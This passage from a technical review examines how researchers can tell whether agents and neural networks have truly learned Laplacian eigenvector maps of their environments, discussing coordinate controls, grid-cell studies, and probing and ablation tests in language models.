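Klissarov and Machado's agent, which used options only to explore, reached 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge within a few million steps. Lintunen and Machado also tested a version of Wayfarer that used options only to explore. This version was competitive in the hardest games to explore but worse overall.

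### Substitutes for the exact answer

Lintunen and Machado report no score for agreement with eigenvectors because they have no exact eigenvectors to compare with. Several other checks are possible, but most would not detect the timer problem.

Orthonormality is easy to measure on a fresh sample of screens, and measuring it would expose a network that had collapsed to a constant, as some of Gomez and colleagues' networks did with images no more than 41 pixels wide. But u1 and u4 of the corridor would pass this check perfectly, and so would a set of lamp functions. Comparing the ripple of several networks shows which is closest to the minimum, but the lamp functions would score best because they really are smoother.

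Agreement between runs is somewhat more informative, because arbitrary rotations and training noise would lower it. But two networks that follow the timer would agree perfectly. Low agreement is also ambiguous when the agents have explored different rooms, because their experience then has different eigenfunctions. Training several representation networks on one agent's recordings would remove that ambiguity.

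Feature attribution, which identifies the parts of the screen an output responds to, addresses the timer problem. Lintunen and Machado's method looks for pixel patterns that both vary in the recordings and affect the output. Their Freeway comparison is the clearest evidence that action prediction can help, although it uses only one training run per condition. In Montezuma's Revenge, the representation responded to keys and doors but also to skulls and laser gates, which move or turn on and off by themselves, so action prediction had evidently not removed everything outside the agent's control.

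Knowing which pixels affect an output does not identify the function computed from them. An output that depends only on the player's position could be u2, u4 or any other function of position. Plotting the output against position shows more about the function, but can miss its dependence on other parts of the state. In one of Klissarov and Machado's tasks, the agent had to fetch a key and carry it back to a door. The first eigenfunction led towards the key and, once the agent had it, back the other way. The same cell therefore had different values before and after the agent picked up the key, and a single map would have combined them.

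An older method uses averages of whole screens to interpret each learned eigenfunction. In *Spectral Inference Networks* (2018), Pfau, Petersen and colleagues averaged the 100 Atari screens that produced the most positive or most negative values of each eigenfunction. Nearly all the eigenfunctions distinguished visible features, such as whether an object was present. In a simpler video of three bouncing balls, the frames with the most extreme values showed that one eigenfunction responded to all three balls crowding into a corner, though its values had no clear relation to the position of any single ball. These averages can suggest what a function represents, but they don't test whether it is an eigenfunction.

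The most impressive evidence in Lintunen and Machado's study is how the options behaved. After only 6% of training, a single option based on the smoothest informative eigenfunction led the agent all the way to a gun in Private Eye, which takes about 600 correct decisions when the agent chooses one action at a time. As in the corridor, any function that rises along the route would lead the agent there, so the result is little evidence that the learned eigenfunction is accurate. Vijayan, Côté-Gauthier and colleagues (2026) observed in a related agent that rewards from eigenfunctions learned online pointed in a useful direction but were locally unreliable. That agent needed a novelty bonus to learn stable options.

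Options that Wayfarer learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also worked in rooms it had never seen, where the agent used them to climb along ropes and avoid skulls. This success cannot come from a map of those rooms, because they were not part of the graph the agent had experienced. It shows that the skill network recognised familiar objects, which is useful but different from learning how rooms connect.

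The strongest substitute for an exact answer is a test on a smaller problem that has one. Pfau and colleagues first tested their method on a two-dimensional hydrogen atom, which has known exact solutions, and recovered the correct energy levels. Such a test validates the method, but a network trained later on a game could still fail.

A researcher could get closer to the game by using a single room of Montezuma's Revenge. The emulator can save and restore the game, so the researcher could start many short random walks from every position, count the moves between positions and compute the eigenvectors. This target would be approximate, because position doesn't capture jumps in progress or the skull. It would also describe a random walk rather than Wayfarer's changing policy. Still, it would allow a numerical comparison in a room where the agent plays.

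The timer problem could be tested separately by showing the network the corridor with a lamp as an image. In the exact eigenvector ordering, the lamp comes before u2 when its switching probability is below 0.146 and after u2 when the probability is higher. Varying that probability would show when the network's first informative output changes from the lamp to the agent's position. If predicting actions works as intended, the change should happen at a probability much lower than 0.146.

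## What agreement shows about an agent's grasp of its environment

Suppose a network's representation scores 0.99 against the exact eigenvectors. Concluding that the agent has grasped the geometry of its environment takes four premises:

1. The eigenvectors capture the geometry in question.
2. The score is high on a measure that suits the claim.
3. The agreement comes from learning about the transitions, and the network did not simply inherit it from its inputs or its training objective.
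4. The agent uses the part of its representation that agrees.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets a similar standard, under which a network has a world model if its computation passes through a representation of the process that generated its data. The definition adds checks that this is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner turns a camera image into a position on a floor plan, and that position is enough to determine the robot's motor commands.

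Good performance cannot replace these premises. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that task performance cannot distinguish between solutions with zero training error. For example, an agent that always walks left reaches the left end of a corridor as reliably as one with a complete map.

### What a perfect match can miss

The eigenvectors leave out rewards and the direction of one-way moves, and they give distances only after scaling. A short list of them can also leave out a wall. In a corridor two cells wide and 32 long, where the agent picks each of the four directions equally often, the ten smoothest eigenvectors vary only along the length, so both cells in a column have the same value. A wall between the two cells of a middle column removes the link between them. Because that link joined equal values, it added nothing to the eigenvectors' variation, and the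 same ten remain the smoothest, with the same eigenvalues. A network could therefore match all ten perfectly without having learned about the wall.

A high score is therefore evidence that the agent has learned the environment's large-scale layout, but only if the measure fits that claim. An average score, for example, can be high even when the representation is missing an eigenvector.

### Coordinates that already look aligned

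In the main gridworld comparisons, by Gomez and colleagues and by Ryu and colleagues, the networks receive each cell's (x, y) coordinates. In a long open corridor, position alone almost equals u2. If x runs from 0 to 1, u2 is proportional to cos(πx), and its cosine similarity with x − ½ is

(2/π²)/√(1/12 × 1/2) = 0.993

A network that output its input unchanged would get this score without any training. The score depends on subtracting the mean from x, which otherwise has a cosine of only 0.50 with u2. Simple nonlinear functions of position also match later eigenvectors. For example, (x − ½)² has a cosine of 0.96 with u3 after its mean is subtracted.

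Walls can break this link. In a room of 5 × 5 cells, for example, thin walls can leave a single spiral path from one corner to the centre, so that some adjacent cells are 15 steps apart. The cells and their coordinates are the same as in the open room, but u2 is now a half-wave along the path. The table shows how much of u2's variance the best weighted sum of the coordinates explains.

| Layout | Variance explained |
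|---|---|
| Long straight corridor | 98.6% |
| Open room, 5 × 5 | 99.2% |
| Two rooms side by side, eight columns in all | 76% |
| Long circular corridor with one wall across it | 72% |
| Spiral, 5 × 5 | 17% |

The two-room figure is for the extreme case where u2 is constant within each room and jumps at the wall between them. Even then, position along the long side explains three quarters of the variance in u2. The two-room grid is often used to illustrate proto-value functions, but it is a poor test of whether a network has learned more than coordinates, and the spiral is a much better one.

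The coordinates cannot explain Gomez and colleagues' best results. Their score is an average over eleven eigenvectors, and two coordinates and a constant could match at most three of them, for a score of 0.27. Their networks scored above 0.99 in most grids, so training added a great deal. The control matters more when researchers judge a representation by its first two or three components, as they do when plotting a map.

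An agent that knows its position in an open corridor can fairly be said to know the corridor's geometry, but it received this knowledge with its input and would have it even if it had never moved. The knowledge is no longer enough once someone adds a wall, because the routes change while the coordinates stay the same.

Raw coordinates are the simplest version of this control. A stricter version fits a readout to an untrained network of the same design, using some cells for fitting and others for testing. In the spiral, the test cells should form a continuous stretch of the path, because a readout that relies on coordinates will interpolate from cells on the other side of the walls and predict the wrong values.

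### Trained-to-match and emergent agreement as evidence

When a network is trained to produce the eigenvectors, a match between its outputs and the eigenvectors shows that the data and the network were sufficient to recover them. It does not show that an agent needed them for anything.

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues' network, which maps pixels to eigenvectors, is an extreme case. They first computed the exact eigenvectors, then trained the network to output the correct values for an image of each of the 84 cells. The error fell to about one in a million. The training images showed no moves, so all the information about transitions came from the target values, and the network could have reached this error by memorising the 84 images.

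Networks trained with ALLO or the older graph drawing objectives deserve more credit for matching the eigenvectors. Their training data contain only single moves, and no single move shows which end of a maze is which. To output the eigenvector u2, a network has to combine thousands of these moves into a function that spans the whole maze. Defenders of this evidence can reasonably say that such a network has extracted the geometry from experience, regardless of why it was trained to do so. An agent that then acts on the result has a usable map. The agreement is therefore evidence that the agent has such a map, but not that its task required one.

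Emergent agreement is better suited to the second claim. If an agent trained only to reach a goal came to represent the smooth eigenvectors, this would suggest that the agent needs them for the task, or at least that learning the task tends to produce them. But a result supports an explanation only to the extent that the result would be less likely if the explanation were false. For some objectives, such as predicting the returns of many random rewards, theory already proves that the best features span the smoothest eigenvectors, so a match mainly shows that training worked.

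The proofs rest on assumptions that real networks seldom meet, so finding the predicted subspace in a real network tests the theory. If a network must represent the environment's geometry to predict many rewards, then one that has learned to predict them has learned that geometry, even if a mathematician could have foreseen the result. This seems right, but whoever chose the rewards deserves part of the credit for what the network learned.

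The most informative match would be one that the training objective does not explain. In the four-state corridor with a reward at each end, the value function has a cosine of zero with u2. If a network trained only to predict those values represented u2 in held-out states better than an untrained network did, the value function could not explain the improvement. The same result would be less conclusive for an agent that also chooses its actions, because the best policy goes left in the left half and right in the right half, and that rule alone has a cosine of 0.92 with u2.

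### The grid-cell precedent

Neuroscientists have debated a similar question about the brain. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that each fire at many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Place cells, in the hippocampus, each fire at one or a few places. In 2017 Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that place cells encode the successor representation and that grid cells correspond to its eigenvectors. If they are right, the brain would be a natural case of emergent alignment.

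The eigenvectors turned out to fit grid cells poorly, although a few resemble some of the neurons. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) note in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that many of the eigenvectors form bands or shapeless blobs, especially in rooms that are not square. Real grid cells come in modules, groups whose lattices are shifted copies of one another, but the model's modules contain only two neurons. The model also produces clean grids only for an animal that wanders randomly, whereas real grid cells are less sensitive to how the animal moves.

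A second line of work trained networks on path integration, the tracking of one's position from one's own movements. Several papers reported that grid-like units emerged, which seemed to show that the task requires grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 such networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit passed a threshold for grid-like firing. Most networks learned to track their position to within 10 cm, but few had grid-like units.

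Whether the networks developed grids depended on how the researchers had them report position. Networks that reported coordinates or simple bumps of activity around a place did not develop grids. Grids appeared when each output's bump had a ring of inhibition of a particular shape around it, and the width of the bump set the spacing of the grid. Dorrell and Whittington explain that outputs of this shape vary most strongly at one spatial frequency, so the target already favours a repeating pattern. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs several bumps of varying width, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position equally well but the grids disappeared.

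The choice of outputs here, much like the choice of rewards in value learning, made one representation the natural solution, and the researchers then found it. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that many objectives can share a solution, so one cannot tell from the solution which objective produced it.

The results of Schaeffer and colleagues are also a reason for caution about scoring networks by linear regression. Some networks had predicted mouse brain activity very well by this method, even though they developed few grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks whose activity had more dimensions made better predictions. They caution that this finding is preliminary, but it is to be expected, since regression can make a wide layer appear to contain almost anything.

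Dorrell and Whittington take a more favourable view of the field. They do not consider the need for fine-tuning fatal, because the brain might use those settings. Their stronger objection is that nobody has observed place cells with the required ring of inhibition. They argue that grid cells do follow from path integration combined with a precise, nonlinear code for position and low, nonnegative firing rates. On this view, an explanation can rely on design choices if there is independent evidence for them. The same standard would suit claims about eigenvectors. Researchers should report which rewards, inputs and architectures produce the alignment and which do not.

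### Tests of learning and use

Five tests would distinguish between the possible explanations of a high score. Researchers have run some of them, but mostly outside reinforcement learning and without exact eigenvectors as the target.

| Test | What it can reveal | Run so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score an untrained network | agreement inherited from the inputs | no known case with gridworld agents |
| Shuffle the transitions before training | agreement that does not depend on them | no known case with gridworld agents |
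| Move a wall without changing how anything looks | whether the representation follows the routes | related test in a language model |
| Hold out states | memorised values | related tests on unseen paths and graphs |
| Remove the aligned subspace | whether the agent uses it | related tests in language models and path-integrating networks |

A researcher can shuffle the transitions by randomly reassigning which states connect, leaving every observation unchanged, and then train a new network. If the new network's representation still agrees well with the original eigenvectors, the inputs account for the agreement.

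Moving a wall is a milder version of the same idea. Suppose a long circular corridor has one invisible wall across it, and a researcher moves the wall to the opposite side. The coordinates explain 72% of the variance in u2 for both wall positions, so they cannot explain a change in the representation. The old and new versions of u2 have a cosine similarity of 0.64. A network that kept the old map would therefore still get a moderate score on the new one, so the researcher should score the network against both maps. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues say they have not yet tested changes of layout.

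Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, made a comparable change in the text they gave to Llama-3.1-8B. They generated random walks over the same 16 words, arranged on either a 4 × 4 grid or a ring, so only the transitions between words differed. When a text mixed both kinds of walk equally, plots of the model's activations showed both layouts, in perpendicular subspaces.

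The numerical measure is less convincing than the plots. It is the Dirichlet energy divided by the overall spread of the activations, so a better match should lower it. But for the ring it rose from 0.785 in short texts to 0.828 after 1,400 words. Unrelated random vectors would score about 1.07, and vectors made only of the ring's two smoothest informative eigenvectors 0.08. Most of the variation in the activations evidently had little to do with the ring.

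Kowalyshyn and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They took the activation at the last word of a grid text and inserted it into a ring text that ended with the same word. In late layers, this almost fully transferred the preference for the word's neighbours in the grid, including neighbours that had never followed the word in the ring text. But the grid text almost certainly contained those moves, since each of the grid's 48 moves occurs about 29 times in 1,400 steps. Replacing a whole activation near the end of the network also replaces most of a finished prediction.

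In their other, more specific intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the model's activations in new ring texts. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while a random direction of the same size and a direction computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model therefore uses information about which graph it is in. It remains open whether that information takes the form of eigenvectors, and they name the comparison with eigenvectors as a next step.

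The most direct way to test whether a network uses part of a representation is to remove that part. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, did this with a path-integrating network of 4,096 units. Removing the units with the most grid-like firing hurt performance about as much as removing random ones. The network depended much more on 604 units whose joint activity formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. Removing 200 of these broke up the torus and left the network almost unable to track its position.

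Only 56 of those 604 units were also among the 604 most grid-like, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance. Scoring units only for their resemblance to grid cells would therefore have identified the wrong part of the network. Most of the important units fired in bands across the room. The eigenvectors of an open room also include bands, so these units may align with the Laplacian better than the grid-like ones do, but Schøyen and colleagues did not measure this.

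*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's use of a representation can change while the representation's agreement with the graph stays the same. The models read a random walk over fruit names arranged on a graph and had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. They did better when the prompt first showed worked examples with the fruits in other arrangements. Yet a linear probe, a simple readout trained to tell which fruits were neighbours, worked equally well with and without the examples, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed.

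Matsutani and colleagues then removed the subspace that the probe used. They retrained the probe and repeated the removal up to 20 times, because the network might hold the same information elsewhere. When the prompt contained examples, this did more damage than removing a random subspace of the same dimension. The graph was just as easy to read from the activations when the prompt had no examples, but the model relied on it less.

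A random subspace is a lenient control because two random dimensions out of 2,560 contain less than 0.1% of the variance on average, so removing them barely disturbs the network. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that their control does not account for the removal of other task-relevant information. For an agent in a gridworld, a stricter control would be a subspace with as much variance as the aligned one but little connection to the eigenvectors. The researcher could also test the agent on a task that doesn't need the layout, such as reporting the colour of a wall. If removing the aligned subspace harmed navigation but not colour reporting, and removing the control subspace did not harm navigation, the agent would very probably be using the aligned subspace to navigate.

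Wayfarer, the Atari agent of Lintunen and Machado, uses its learned functions by construction, so there the uncertain premise is the agreement itself.

### When agreement is low

A low score is also ambiguous, because an agent may represent the geometry in another form. For example, a network could represent a corridor of 15 states with eight units in two groups. As the agent moves along, the three units in the first group become active in rotation, each in every third state, and the five in the second group do the same, each in every fifth state. Every state then has its own combination of active units, and a step to the right moves the activity to the next unit in each group. The eight units track position perfectly, but their best weighted sum explains only 10% of the variance in u2. Grid-cell modules work on a similar principle, and Dorrell and Whittington stress that reading position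 from several modules requires a nonlinear decoder.

The representation used as ground truth can also be wrong for the task. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that path-integrates without learning any grid-like units. Judging the network by whether it had grid cells would have led to the wrong conclusion that it could not path-integrate.

Trained agents can divide their knowledge between different forms. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 20 networks by reward to find goals in 8 × 8 grids with a new layout every time. At each step, an agent could choose either a direction or one of the objects in the neighbouring cells. They identified the ten units in each network that best predicted its choices of direction, and the ten that best predicted its choices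 of object. Switching off either group mainly harmed agents that could make only that type of choice.

Once the agent had come across a landmark, the main components of the direction units formed a recognisable map of the grid. The main components of the object units separated landmarks from other places but showed no spatial layout. Lan and colleagues found no strong evidence of grid cells and did not compare the units with eigenvectors. The direction units might well match the smoothest eigenvectors of an open grid, but the agents received noisy locations for the landmarks and the goal, so the coordinate control would be essential. The object units would probably score badly, although the agent relied on them to move between neighbouring states.

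A researcher who finds a low score can try a nonlinear decoder, which would easily recover u2 from the 15-state code. But a decoder that flexible could also compute u2 from raw coordinates in the spiral, given enough cells to learn from, so its success would mean little unless the same decoder failed on an untrained network.
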